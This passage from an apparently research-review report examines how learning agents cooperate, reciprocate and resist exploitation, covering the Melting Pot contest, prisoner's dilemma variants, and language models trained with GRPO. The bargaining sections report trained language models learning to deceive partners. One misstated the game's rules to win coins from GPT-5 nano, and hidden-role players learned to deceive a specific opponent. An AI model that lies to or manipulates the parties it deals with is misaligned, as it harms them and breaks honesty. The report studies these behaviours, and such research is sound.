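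If an entry has a base chance of 0.8, a reciprocity of 0.4 and a convention following of 0.5, its expected score in a scenario that demands only reciprocity and convention following is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.07. In a scenario with no demands, its expected score is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21.

Fitting works backward from the scores to the abilities. The program starts with every ability equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and with a base chance that is probably high. It then finds the values that best account for the scores, allowing for random variation around the expected score. An entry whose scores fall sharply whenever reciprocity is demanded gets a low estimate for reciprocity.

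The table gives the estimates for four of the 26 entries, including the winner, Team 1. The last two columns come from putting the estimates into the formula.

| Entry from | Base chance | Visitor | Convention following | Reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
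| Team 8 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team 10 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries showed more reciprocity and convention following. Some lower-scoring entries also did better on the "prosocial newcomers" demand. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams, including some that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperating brought no extra benefit.

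The winner's expected score halves when a scenario demands reciprocity, while Team 4's stays about the same. A higher ability figure does not always mean a higher expected score, however. Team 10 has a much higher reciprocity figure than the winner, so its score falls less when reciprocity is demanded. But its score starts from a lower level, so the formula gives it a slightly lower score than the winner in a scenario that demands only reciprocity.

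### Scoring well without cooperating

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how an average can hide a lack of reciprocity. The contest's public scenarios included a visit to bots that always cooperate and a visit to bots that cooperate until someone defects on them, then always defect. A visitor that always defects scores 50 with the first kind of partner and 14 with the second, an average of 32. Tit-for-tat scores 30 with both. The constant defector therefore ranks higher, even though it scores less than half as much as tit-for-tat with the partner that reciprocates. Adding more unfamiliar partners of both kinds won't fix this ranking if the score rewards exploitation in one scenario more than it penalises it in the other.

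Holding out scenarios stops a team from memorising particular bots, so a high score is reasonable evidence that a population will keep earning well with bots of the same general kind. A policy that doesn't respond to what others do loses little when they change, so it can be very robust by the definition of the social robustness gap. But a high score can come from finding the shortest path to a berry or shooting first, as well as from cooperating.

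The winner's "visitor" ability, for example, is the highest in the table. It is above the winner's base chance, so the formula predicts a *better* score when strangers outnumber the winner's agents. This shows that the agents earn well among strangers, but the low background returns suggest that the strangers often didn't benefit from their presence.

Hand-written rules can still be cooperative. The winner's cleaners keep the river clean for everyone, including the bots, which most selfish learners never managed. But the programmers worked out when to clean, and the score doesn't show whether an agent could have done so in a game the programmers hadn't studied.

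### How far to trust the profiles

The finding about base chances is compatible with exploitation, but equally with plain competence, which Tešić and colleagues also mention. They describe the base chance, ρ, as the probability of success when a scenario makes no demands, but in their formula that probability is ρ⁷. Because many demands are rare, ρ supplies most of the factors in the formula for most scenarios, so any entry that scores well overall will tend to get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success.

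The choice of tags could also have biased the results. Three of the 16 tags duplicated others, which left 13. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. They measured this on the 18 leading entries, so they selected tags for scenarios where those entries, as a group, scored lower. In an earlier analysis of the contest, Trivedi and colleagues had found the winner very good at being a visitor, at defence and at flexibility, but only the visitor tag was among the seven. A profile built from all 13 tags might well have been more favourable to the winner.

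Duplicate tags also make some of the ability labels arbitrary. "Time pressure" appears in the same scenarios as "partner choice" and "ostracism", so the ability called coping with time pressure could equally be called choosing partners. "Teaching" can't be separated from "sanctioning" either. Other tags occur in only a few scenarios, so the estimates of those abilities have wide margins of error. That may be why the entries seem to differ so little in teaching and forgiveness.

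The model leaves out the substrates altogether. This is a serious omission, because when Trivedi and colleagues had a program predict scores from both tags and substrates, its three most useful inputs were the visitor tag, Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. If a demand occurs mostly in one game, skill at that game will pass for the ability. Convention following may have a further problem of this sort. The winning team submitted one version of its Allelopathic Harvest policy that prefers red and one that prefers green, and its three entries got convention-following abilities from 0.44 to 0.61. An agent whose built-in colour happens to match the local custom looks as if it were following it. (The entries may have differed in other ways too.)

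For several entries, the tags predicted scores poorly. Tešić and colleagues therefore discuss only the profiles of entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores, a modest threshold. For one or two low-scoring entries, predicting the average every time worked at least as well as the model. The table above draws on their full list of estimates, which includes the poorly predicted entries. They averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, with 16 blocks per scenario for most entries, and held out a fifth of the blocks to test the model. This test was fairly easy because the model had usually been fitted to other blocks from the same scenario, so the results are little evidence of how well it would predict scores in new scenarios.

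The winner's low reciprocity is better supported than the rest. Its uncertainty range, 0.38 to 0.45, is far below Team 4's, 0.76 to 0.91. In Trivedi and colleagues' first model, which did include the substrates, the winner also ranked last of eight entries at the prisoner's dilemma. The winning team published its rules, and those for that game contain no reciprocity, so the ability doesn't have to be inferred from scores alone.

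## Reciprocity under new preferences and accidental defections

Agents that learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma by themselves usually don't end up reciprocating, as the contest winner's hand-written rules did. Early in training, their moves are close to random and hardly depend on what the other player did. Defecting therefore earns more, as it does in a single round, and both learners drift toward it. Once both nearly always defect, a learner that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1, and its partner hasn't learned to cooperate in return.

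Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, trace this to algorithms that optimise against the opponent's current strategy and ignore how that strategy will change in response. They add a probing phase, in which each agent finds out how its opponent's play shifts after an update and adjusts its rewards accordingly. (Advantage Alignment, which the next section covers, also takes account of the other player's learning.)

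A fixed tit-for-tat partner makes cooperation much easier to learn because it already retaliates against defection when learning begins. Defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 + 0 points over two rounds, while cooperating in both earns 6. The learner must look ahead to take this into account. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, found that agents planning one round ahead averaged 1.04 points per round with tit-for-tat, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. Agents planning three rounds ahead averaged 2.97.

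A policy learned this way suits that partner but may not suit the next. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn. The defector averages 3, as much as from mutual cooperation, while win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5. The same defector averages close to 1 against tit-for-tat. Mahadew and Shock's agents learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat but learned to exploit win-stay, lose-shift in this way when the game included occasional errors.

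### Redrawing the agents' preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, points out that a learner who met constant defectors in half its games and tit-for-tat in the other half would learn to follow its partner's lead. Two learners that have both settled on defection never give each other that variety. Baker's method supplies it by changing the rewards. At the start of each episode, the training program divides the agents into groups at random and draws weights that fix how much each agent shares in the others' rewards. Agent *i* then learns from

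*r*ᵢ′ = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ · *r*ⱼ

where *r*ⱼ is what agent *j* earned in the game and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i*'s reward puts on it. An agent's weights add up to 1 and are zero for anyone outside its group. Agents see the weights only with random errors. Each knows how large its own errors tend to be, and some see the weights far more clearly than others. In the tests, all agents go back to the ordinary selfish game and know it for certain.

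Baker's prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 4 and −2 if only one player defects. Cooperating therefore always costs a player 2 and gives the partner 4. If a player's reward puts weight *w* on the partner's earnings, cooperating changes it by

4*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 6*w* − 2

so a player with *w* above one third gains by cooperating even in a single round. A player that can't see *w* clearly has to judge from the partner's behaviour. Cooperation suggests that the two share a group, in which case cooperating back is likely to pay. Defection suggests that they don't.

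That explains why an uncertain agent would reciprocate, but the agents in the tests know that they are selfish. They probably still reciprocate because, in training, a selfish agent often meets partners who are unsure of the relationship and copy its behavior, much as tit-for-tat would. Baker notes a precedent in economics, where Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that uncertainty about the other player's payoffs can sustain cooperation even in a game with a known last round.

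Over ten independent runs, selfish learners converged to mutual defection, while agents trained with Baker's method learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. Baker then paired the trained agents with two scripted partners, one that always defects and one that always cooperates. The trained agents defected more often against the defector, so their cooperation depended on how their partner behaved.

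Experiments that removed parts of the method support this explanation. When both agents received identical readings of the weights, they never learned reciprocity and ended up defecting against each other. When their readings differed but were equally reliable, they learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity failed to emerge when group members shared rewards equally and saw the weights without error. Baker also found it crucial to vary the agents in training by giving each one a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy.

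The scripted partners were new to the agents, and nobody trained during the test, so this is a zero-shot result. The change of preferences is a weaker test, because two players can only be grouped together or apart, so about half the training episodes already had no sharing. Both scripts are also unconditional, so the test can't show how the agents would do with a stranger that reciprocates by a different rule, such as grim trigger. In one comparison, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected just once more against the defector than against the cooperator, a lenient threshold for a game of about ten rounds.

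Baker also tested whether agents can judge a partner from its dealings with others. In each round, two of three agents played while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched a scripted player that either always cooperated or always defected, and played against it only in the last round. The agent usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector.

In a harder test, the agent first established some cooperation with a second trained agent, which then played against an agent that always defected. Finally, the first agent faced both. It should cooperate with its old partner and defect against the constant defector, even though it may have just seen that partner retaliate justifiably by defecting. In some runs, it cooperated with its old partner up to 60% more than with the defector, but this required heavy use of earlier policy versions in training.

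Cooperation between two agents can also harm a third. In a survival game called Oasis, there is food for only two of the three agents. After training with random preferences, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two worked together to keep it from the food. There were fewer deaths in total than among selfish agents, so the average return improved. Baker tested only small groups like this one, and learning was slow, with a thousand training iterations in Oasis taking about 3.8 million episodes.

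### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

If Anna and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Anna defects by accident, Ben defects in the next round while Anna cooperates, then Anna defects while Ben cooperates, and they keep taking turns defecting. A second accident may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection until a third accident. Baker's warning that tit-for-tat players can't recover from an error and "will defect forever" is therefore not quite right.

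The long-run average is easy to work out. Let each intended move come out wrong with a small probability ε, independently of everything else. Anna's move copies Ben's previous one, which copied Anna's from the round before, and so on back to the start. Each copy may contain an error, so after enough copies the move is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. The two moves in any one round belong to separate chains of copies that never meet, which makes them independent. All four outcomes therefore become equally frequent, and each player averages

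(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

instead of 3. The error rate doesn't appear in this result. It only sets how fast the decline happens, since the chance that a player cooperates in round *t* is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*t*. With 1% errors, the expected payoff is still 2.90 in round 10 but has dropped to 2.38 by round 100. A short test can therefore miss the problem almost entirely. Hardly any of the loss comes from the errors themselves, because two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.99 at the same error rate.

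The usual fix is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability *g* after its partner defects. The table gives long-run averages per round for several values of *g*. The first column of results includes a 1% error rate, and the others assume no errors.

| Chance of forgiving | Two such players | One such player with a constant defector | The defector |
|---|---|---|---|
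| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the points lost to errors and gives up only a tenth of a point per round to a constant defector. Forgiving more often gains little with a fellow forgiver and loses more to the defector. Too much forgiveness also gives a cooperative partner a reason to defect. A single defection gains the partner 2 points immediately, but the partner loses 3 in the next round if the forgiver retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. Defecting therefore raises the partner's expected score once *g* is above one third.

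### Guessing whether a defection was deliberate

A fixed chance of forgiveness treats every defection alike. Mahadew and Shock instead built agents that estimate whether the partner meant to defect. Each agent knows the error rate ε and learns during the game how its partner tends to respond. If it believes that the partner intended to cooperate with probability *p* and then sees a defection, the chance that the defection was an accident is

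ε*p* / (ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*))

which is above one half whenever *p* is above 1 − ε. The agents choose moves using active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that values a move both for its expected payoff and for what it would reveal about the partner.

This worked reasonably well with tit-for-tat. With two inferring agents, the share of rounds in which both cooperated was 0.80 at 5% errors and 0.60 at 10%, but only 0.25 at 15%. The beliefs the agents had formed after 500 rounds explain the drop. At 10% errors, *p* was 0.907 following mutual cooperation, so by the formula a defection was an accident with probability 52%. At 15% it was 0.761, and the probability was 36%. (The agents actually plan several rounds ahead, so they don't retaliate at exactly this threshold.)

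When an agent mistakes an accidental defection for hostility, it defects on purpose. Its partner correctly infers that this defection was deliberate and retaliates, and each agent lowers its estimate of the other. A tit-for-tat partner keeps no such estimate. It intends to cooperate after any cooperative move, however often the inferring agent has defected by mistake, so that agent can keep learning that cooperation works.

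Mahadew and Shock chose the agents' settings separately for the two kinds of partner, which hides part of the problem. With a tit-for-tat partner, the agents planned three rounds ahead and updated their model of the partner every 10 rounds, while in self-play they planned five rounds ahead and updated every 50. The tuning runs were shorter than the main experiment but covered all combinations, so they also show how the agent set up for tit-for-tat does with a copy of itself. The table gives points per round. The last column is the long-run average for two generous tit-for-tat players who forgive one third of defections, calculated as in the previous table.

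| Error rate | Set up for tit-for-tat, with tit-for-tat | Same settings, with a copy | Set up for self-play, with a copy | Two generous tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 2.78 | 2.29 | 2.80 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 2.57 | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 |
| 15% | 2.37 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 2.64 |
| 20% | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 2.56 |

The agent set up for tit-for-tat loses half a point with a copy of itself at an error rate of 5%. At 10%, the pair does worse than two plain tit-for-tat players, who average 2.25. Success with a fixed partner is therefore weak evidence of success in self-play. In most of this report's cases the failure is the reverse, with agents that do well in self-play doing badly with other partners. Slower updating delays the loss, because a few accidental defections then change each agent's beliefs less.

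The decline with tit-for-tat is mostly unavoidable. A player who always tried to cooperate with it would average 2.64 at a 10% error rate, close to the agent's 2.57. In self-play, generous tit-for-tat, which makes no inferences, does about as well as the inferring agents at low error rates and much better at high ones.

However, cooperation under mutual inference doesn't have to collapse. When Mahadew and Shock started both agents with beliefs that favoured reciprocity, both cooperated in 71% of rounds at a 15% error rate, compared with 26% in matching runs with neutral beliefs. Two players who always intended to cooperate would both do so in only 72% of rounds at that error rate. When the initial beliefs favoured defection, the agents both cooperated in just 14% of rounds. The outcome at high error rates therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs about each other, which a designer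 can set only for their own agents.

### Cooperating with a partner who keeps learning

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid the need to observe the partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move. It then estimates the partner's return with its own value function, as if the two had changed places:

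cooperative value = Q(*my move*, *your move*) + α · Q(*your predicted response*, *my move*)

where Q is the agent's own estimate of future reward, with its own move written first, and α sets how much the partner counts. A minus sign in place of the plus gives a policy that tries to hurt the partner.

In self-play, agents that used the cooperative value reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and two other matrix games. When a cooperative agent was paired with a selfish learner that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it earned 0.7 per round and its partner earned 3.7. Mutual defection gives each player 1 per round in this version of the game, so the cooperative agent would have done better by never cooperating.

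Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch policies. It keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of those expected from a cooperator, and when the total passes a threshold, it uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. With this rule, the agent and the PPO learner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6, while two PPO learners earned 2. The switching agent worked even when its policies stayed frozen, which fits the earlier point that learners cooperate when a partner's fixed rule makes cooperation worthwhile.

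The PPO partner kept learning throughout, though, and the scores come from the last five episodes. They show that the agent can get an unfamiliar partner to cooperate, given time, but they don't include the reward lost before the partner learned to do so. A partner that had finished learning might never change. Punishment was also less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where the pair earned 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, although the results varied too much between runs to tell which agent did better.

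### Reputation among agents who rarely meet

An agent can retaliate directly only if it meets the same partner again. In larger groups, agents can instead rely on reputation, but then an action is rewarded only after one agent has reported it and another has acted on the report. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary learning algorithms can't trace rewards back through such a chain. In their game, a donor gives up some of its own reward to benefit a recipient, which then sends out a rating of the donor. The learner fits a model of every other agent's giving and rating rules from public observations. It then differentiates through these models to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reward.

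One learner faced a fixed population of two, a constant defector and an agent that gives more when its own reputation and its partner's are good. The learner reached about 99% of the full-cooperation payoff, while two standard methods learned to give almost nothing. When Lin and colleagues changed the matching rule so that each donor met each recipient only once per episode, the learner's payoff dropped to 79%. It still gave different amounts to different partners, but it now rated everyone the same. The new rule applied during learning, so the drop shows that the method depends partly on repeated meetings. The experiment doesn't test how an agent trained under one matching rule would perform under the other.

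Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to assign reputations as well as act on them. Ten agents hold private opinions of one another, from −1 to 1, and share them with their neighbours in a network. In one experiment, a single learner joined nine scripted agents that cooperate only with players whose reputation is above 0.5. A scripted agent raises its opinion of a player by 0.25 after each cooperative act, so going by its own experience alone, it starts cooperating after three such acts. The learner discovered that this early cooperation was worthwhile. Its favourable opinions of the scripted agents then spread, and those agents began to cooperate with one another too. In a mixed population, the learner cooperated slightly less with agents that cooperate unconditionally, since they never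 punish defection.

The learner trains among these scripted agents, so they are no longer unfamiliar by the end of training, when its results are measured. Cooperation also emerged in self-play, where all ten agents learn together, but the agents followed an odd rule. On a fully connected network, they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with partners they had just defected against. A tit-for-tat partner would respond to each of those defections by defecting.

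On networks with a few well-connected hubs, the hub agents learned much the same rule. Agents at the edges learned to cooperate almost always, except after mutual cooperation, when they sometimes defected. Even within one population, the rule of reciprocity an agent learned depended on its place in the network, so an agent moved from the edge to a hub would follow the wrong rule for its new position.

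## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in bargaining games

Small networks that learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma from scratch usually end up defecting against each other. A language model starts out more inclined to cooperate, because it has learned from human writing, which contains plenty of cooperation, and its developers have usually trained it to be agreeable. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this inclination survives reinforcement learning.

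The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had 4 to 8 billion parameters each, and were trained on three ten-round games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The models have probably read about it, so the prompt omits the game's name and labels the two moves A and B. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each knows what the items are worth to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information.

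### Ten coins and a secret hand

In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1, so neither knows how much it values the coins until it learns the other's hand. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round.

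A pair scores the most when the player with the winning hand gets all ten coins, which gives that player 100 points and the other 0. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so each averages 50 points. The table shows average points per round, calculated from the rules.

| Behaviour | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
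| First always claims ten, second cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
| Both always claim ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| First always claims ten and convinces the second that it always holds the winning hand | 55 | 0 |

A player who acts greedily gains 2.5 points per round, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other player's score by 25. A player who also lies successfully gains another 2.5 and lowers the other player's score by another 25. Each gain is only a tenth of the harm, so one might expect a model with cooperative habits to resist the temptation.

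### Ordinary training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models on rewards. The model plays a group of games that share the same random draws. If *G*ₜ is the discounted return from round *t* onward, the advantage of what a player did in that round is

*A*ₜ = *G*ₜ − (mean *G*ₜ in the other games of the group)

and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. One model played both sides, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

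Every model ended at or near the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started above it and declined. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling to the greedy payoff, while Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all ten coins. They probably stayed honest because lying gained them nothing when their partner would claim all ten coins whatever they told it.

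The same kind of training led a model to lie when it had a different partner. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model with fixed weights. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to outscore GPT-5 nano, and its lead kept growing. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-5 nano accepted its request for the larger share.

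A 7-billion-parameter model trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, learned by trial and error to exploit it in the same way. In one transcript, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was all arithmetic, with nothing about whether the other player might be lying. Both opponents ran at low reasoning effort, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single training run. Newer or more careful models may not be vulnerable to this tactic.

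### Crediting an action for its effect on the partner

One possible fix is to train each agent on the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, this produced agents that earned the maximum reward when playing with copies of themselves, but greedy agents exploited them easily, much as aggressive bots exploited some of Melting Pot's prosocial agents.

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted to language models, leaves each agent's reward selfish and changes the credit that each action receives. Write *A*ₜ for the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ for its partner's. The credit is

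*A*ₜ + βγ · *B*ₜ · (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

where γ is a discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, this is ordinary GRPO.

The added term makes sense if the partner is learning too. Suppose the partner helped the agent in round 1. Whether it does so again depends on the return it receives afterwards, which depends partly on the agent's later moves. The agent can therefore encourage the helpful action by treating the partner well in round 2. The theory behind the method assumes that a player chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's expected return, so an action becomes more frequent when it brings the partner a higher return.

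In the formula, the bracket measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent, and *B*ₜ measures how well the current round's actions turn out for the partner. The table shows the calculation for round 2, using made-up advantages and the settings from the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9).

| Agent's advantage in round 1 | Partner's advantage in round 2 | Added credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +1.62 |
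| +2 | −2 | −1.62 |
| −2 | +2 | −1.62 |
| −2 | −2 | +1.62 |

So the agent gets extra credit for being kind after a good round and for being harsh after a bad one. Exploiting a partner after a good round subtracts 1.62 from its credit, which can outweigh the immediate gain. The last row also shows the risk of making β too large. Agents can then earn credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

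Training also uses a buffer of earlier versions of the model, which serve as opponents in half the games. Storing them takes little space because only the added weights differ. Like Baker's random preferences, the buffer varies the partners, so the agents are less likely to get stuck in mutual defection.

With β set to 0 and the buffer left in place, three training runs failed to learn cooperation, so the buffer alone isn't enough and the added term matters. This ablation doesn't test whether the term would work without the buffer.

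### Opponents that try to exploit the agent

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents trained by Advantage Alignment learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with themselves and with a constant cooperator, and lost only the opening round to a constant defector. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of the reward for full cooperation. Piche and colleagues first described the agents' strategy in this game as close to grim trigger, but a transcript in a later version of the paper shows an agent defecting for two rounds after a single defection, then cooperating again. In Trust-and-Split, the agents cooperated with themselves and with the agents trained on summed rewards, and almost always defected against greedy agents.

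These partners all had fixed policies. For a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a GRPO learner against them, as they had earlier trained one against GPT-OSS-120B. This time the learner came to cooperate.

The payoffs explain the difference. A player who claims all ten coins with a losing hand gains 5 points. If the partner retaliates in the next round, the player loses 50 points whenever it holds the winning hand, which is half the time, so the expected loss is 25 points. Claiming all the coins is therefore worthwhile only against a partner that doesn't retaliate, and GPT-OSS-120B evidently let enough of these claims go unpunished.

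The Advantage Alignment agents had trained in this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not, so the comparison is not quite even. Resisting exploitation is also easier than getting a partner to cooperate. An agent that always claims ten coins is hard to exploit, but its partner's best response is to claim ten too, and both then average 27.5. The stronger result is that a selfish learner did better by cooperating.

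It is also only one attempt at exploitation by one algorithm. Another might find a weakness it missed, as happened with DORA in two-player Diplomacy.

### Two greedy runs in eight

Advantage Alignment doesn't always work. Two of eight training runs in Trust-and-Split, and two of eight in Split No-Comm, ended at the payoff of constant greed. One run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. With six successes in eight runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

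Piche and colleagues attribute the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model assigned to its own words while playing and those the training program calculated for them. As the mismatch grew, the updates got worse, the model's language degraded, and it often failed to follow the required format. If that diagnosis is right, better software might fix the problem without changing the method.

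Averages can hide such failures. If six pairs of agents earn 50 points per round and two pairs earn 27.5, the mean is 44.4, which suggests slightly imperfect cooperation, although no pair behaves that way. Anyone who wants to use such an agent should test the particular one they trained.

The tests are good evidence that the agent is robust to unconditional partners and to a selfish opponent that has time to experiment. But an opponent that plays the agent for only one ten-round game doesn't have hours to learn that cooperating gives it a higher return. The tests also don't include people, players who reciprocate by another rule, or the accidental defections that tit-for-tat handles badly.

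Trust-and-Split also makes retaliation unusually easy because both hands become public after every round, which exposes any lie. In most real bargaining, a party may never learn what the goods were worth to the other side, so an agent that retaliates against exposed lies would have nothing to respond to. Retaliation is also harder in games with more than two players, since punishing one player may hurt the rest. Piche and colleagues leave these games for future work.

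### New games and new opponents

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* separates two kinds of transfer that a single test score would combine. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning turns, then trained it with GRPO on three hidden-role games. One was Werewolves, in which a majority of villagers tries to vote out two secret werewolves. Rewards depended only on whether the model won or lost, apart from a penalty for unreadable moves. The learner held one seat, frozen copies of the imitation model were its teammates, and the larger Gemma-3-27B played the other team.

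The researchers then tested teams consisting only of the trained model on the training games and three new ones. These teams played against Gemma and, separately, against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The table shows win rates before and after GRPO.

| Games | Against Gemma (training opponent) | Against Qwen3.8 (new opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 56.7% → 81.1% | 46.4% → 57.2% |
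| New games | 39.7% → 54.4% | 31.9% → 37.5% |

GRPO raised the win rate by 24.4 percentage points when the games and opponent were the same as in training, 14.7 with new games, 10.8 with a new opponent and 5.6 with both. Comparing these gains is fairer than comparing win rates because the new opponent, Qwen3.8, was stronger to begin with. On these figures, a new opponent reduced the gain slightly more than new games did.

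The average also obscures a sharp difference between roles. Over all six games, the majority side gained about as much against Qwen3.8, the new opponent (40.8% to 57.2%), as against Gemma, the old one (44.4% to 61.1%). The hidden side, which wins by deceiving the others, improved from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8, so it seems to have learned what deceives Gemma specifically.

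The majority side's success was shown only with teammates that were copies of the same trained model. After training, 43% of the model's speeches nearly repeated an earlier one, up from 19%. In one game of Werewolves, three villagers copied a teammate's accusation almost word for word, so closely that one of them complained in the third person that others were targeting her. All four then voted out a werewolf. Copying coordinates votes effectively if everyone on the team does it, but the test doesn't show whether it would work with unfamiliar teammates.

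Longer training made the problem worse. Between 180 and 240 updates, the trained model's win rate against Gemma rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on the new ones. Much of the loss came from hidden-role play. In the new game Resistance, spies win by secretly sabotaging missions. Over the same period, the share of missions the model sabotaged when it joined them as a spy fell from 98% to 60%, and its wins as a spy fell from 52 to 27 out of 60.

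The researchers chose the 180-update version because it scored highest on the new games, so its 54.4% is probably too high. A repeat of the same training had fallen to 38.1% on the new games after 180 updates, below its starting score. Ten shorter-batch runs, all tested at a fixed stopping point, averaged 45.8%, which is a better estimate of the method's typical performance.

### Accuracy under peer pressure

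In the KAIROS benchmark, introduced in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, a model first answers multiple-choice questions alone. It then gets the same questions along with the answers of three to six simulated peers and a record of four earlier rounds. Each peer either repeats the model's original answer or gives a different one. The peers who disagree are all wrong if the model was right, but if it was wrong, some give the correct answer and others a plausible mistake.

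The record sets how often the peers agreed with the model in the past, which the benchmark treats as trust. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers against plausible dissent from peers who had never agreed with it, but only 54.0% when the peers had always agreed with it.

GRPO raised accuracy, but its effect on the drop depended on whether the model saw peers during training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on one set of difficult reasoning questions.

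| Training | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.68% | 51.20% |
| GRPO without peers | 83.53% | 65.27% |
| GRPO with peers | 76.65% | 74.25% |

Training without peers widened the accuracy drop from 7 points to 18, but that model still answered more questions correctly under pressure than the original did. In the published results for five models and nine sets of questions, with a reward only for correct answers, the change in accuracy worsened in 39 of 45 cases after training without peers and in 28 of 45 after training with them. By the benchmark's relative measure, models trained with peers lost 7.26% of their accuracy on average, about the same as the original models' 7.70%, while models trained to imitate correct answers lost 15.82%. These averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that its best GRPO setup reduced robustness.

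Part of the widening is arithmetic. Let *p* be a model's accuracy alone, *R* the share of its correct answers that it keeps, and *U* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Its accuracy with peers is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*U*

After interacting with peers, a model might keep 85% of its correct answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy alone is 50%, these rates raise it to 57.5%. If its accuracy alone is 80%, the same rates lower it to 74%. A more accurate model has more correct answers to lose, so peers can lower its accuracy by more even if it is no easier to sway.

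The effect of model size is less clear. A 2026 conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, reports that larger models resist peer influence better and that carefully configured GRPO makes smaller ones more accurate and more robust. On the conference poster, Song, Pala and colleagues attribute a robustness gain of about 4% in larger models to training with peers. The 2025 text reported a loss of about 4% for the smallest.

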